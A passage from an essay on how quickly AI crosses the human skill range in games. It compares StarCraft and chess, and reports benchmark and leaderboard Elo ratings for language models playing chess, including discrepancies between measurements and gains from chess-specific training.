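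Regan gave reasons why rates should differ even without new methods. He thought three features of a game decide whether people or computers have the advantage: how far ahead tactical sequences run, how much tactics contribute to long-term strategy, and how many reasonable moves a typical position offers. Chess favours computers on all three, because its tactics are often short and a position may have only one good move. The number of steps is not one of these features, so programs could take very different lengths of time on two equally deep games.

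StarCraft adds another crossing time but no step count. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) estimates that programs took about 21 years to get from beginner to high professional level. The game came out in 1998 with a built-in computer opponent, so its programmers could draw on decades of work on other games. The short crossing time may therefore be due to the late start rather than a narrow range of skill.

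### Language models at chess

Language models are now getting better at chess, as earlier chess programs did, but they learn mainly from text, and general-purpose models receive no special training to play at a high level. Chess has as many steps for them as it had for Deep Blue, so any difference in speed must come from the machines and the people building them.

In 2025 most language models were still near the bottom of the skill range in chess. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) first tested models against an opponent that moved at random. The models could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves. Even so, only models trained to reason at length before answering scored above 50%. The others won 0.7% of their games on average and lost most of the rest by failing to follow the instructions for making a move.

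Kolasani and colleagues then matched the best models against a chess program with adjustable strength. OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, reached about 758 Elo on a scale tied to Chess.com ratings, slightly above the site's average user. *ChessArena* (2026) found a similar limit in more than 800 games among 13 language models, none of which beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs.

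The measurements from late 2026 are much higher, but they differ from one another. Bhaskar and colleagues had each model play 32 games against eight chess programs and tied the results to Lichess ratings. The online leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, by chessbenchllm, also uses a Lichess scale. The table compares the two sets of ratings for three models, all at high reasoning effort. The leaderboard's figures are from November 2026.

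| Model | Bhaskar and colleagues | chessbenchllm | 95% interval on the leaderboard | Difference in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 735 | 490–980 | 5.7 |

A rating from 32 games has a 95% margin of at least 120 points either way, which is too small to explain the last two rows. A difference between the scales can't explain them either, because the two measurements agree on Gemini. The way each test presents the game may matter more. Kolasani and colleagues found that results varied widely with the wording of the prompt and the format of the conversation.

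The top model on the leaderboard was Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243, which the site converts to a FIDE rating of about 2132. That would put it eight steps above a beginner rated 600 and almost four below Carlsen, but the estimate is based on only 13 games. GPT-6 Astra, with 61 games, was rated 1996. Bhaskar and colleagues put the median grandmaster at 2730 on the Lichess scale, 2.8 steps above Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest general model they tested.

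Kaggle's Game Arena, where AI models compete, can't add to these figures because it ranks the models against one another. Chessdom reported that o3 won Game Arena's first chess exhibition. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash later took the top places, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*.

The start of this crossing is as hard to date as the others. GPT-4, released in March 2023, is rated 6 on the leaderboard, well below the 400 assigned to random play. But GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an older kind of model released that September, is rated 1643, above both o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites a separate estimate of about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. One language model was well past beginner strength in 2023, but many newer ones still lost to random play two years later.

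The best rating on the leaderboard rose by 600 points in just over three years, from GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct to Gemini 4 Carbon. That is about one step a year, roughly four times the average rate for chess programs between 1957 and 2006, though the top rating alone is uncertain by about one step in either direction.

Models built for chess improve faster still. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* estimates a rating of 2630 for a Llama model trained on chess. Bhaskar and colleagues' own model, QUEEN, went from 1782 to 2697 in seven rounds of training, a gain of 4.8 steps. QUEEN had help that beginners don't, because it connects a small language model to a chess network that already plays at close to superhuman strength.
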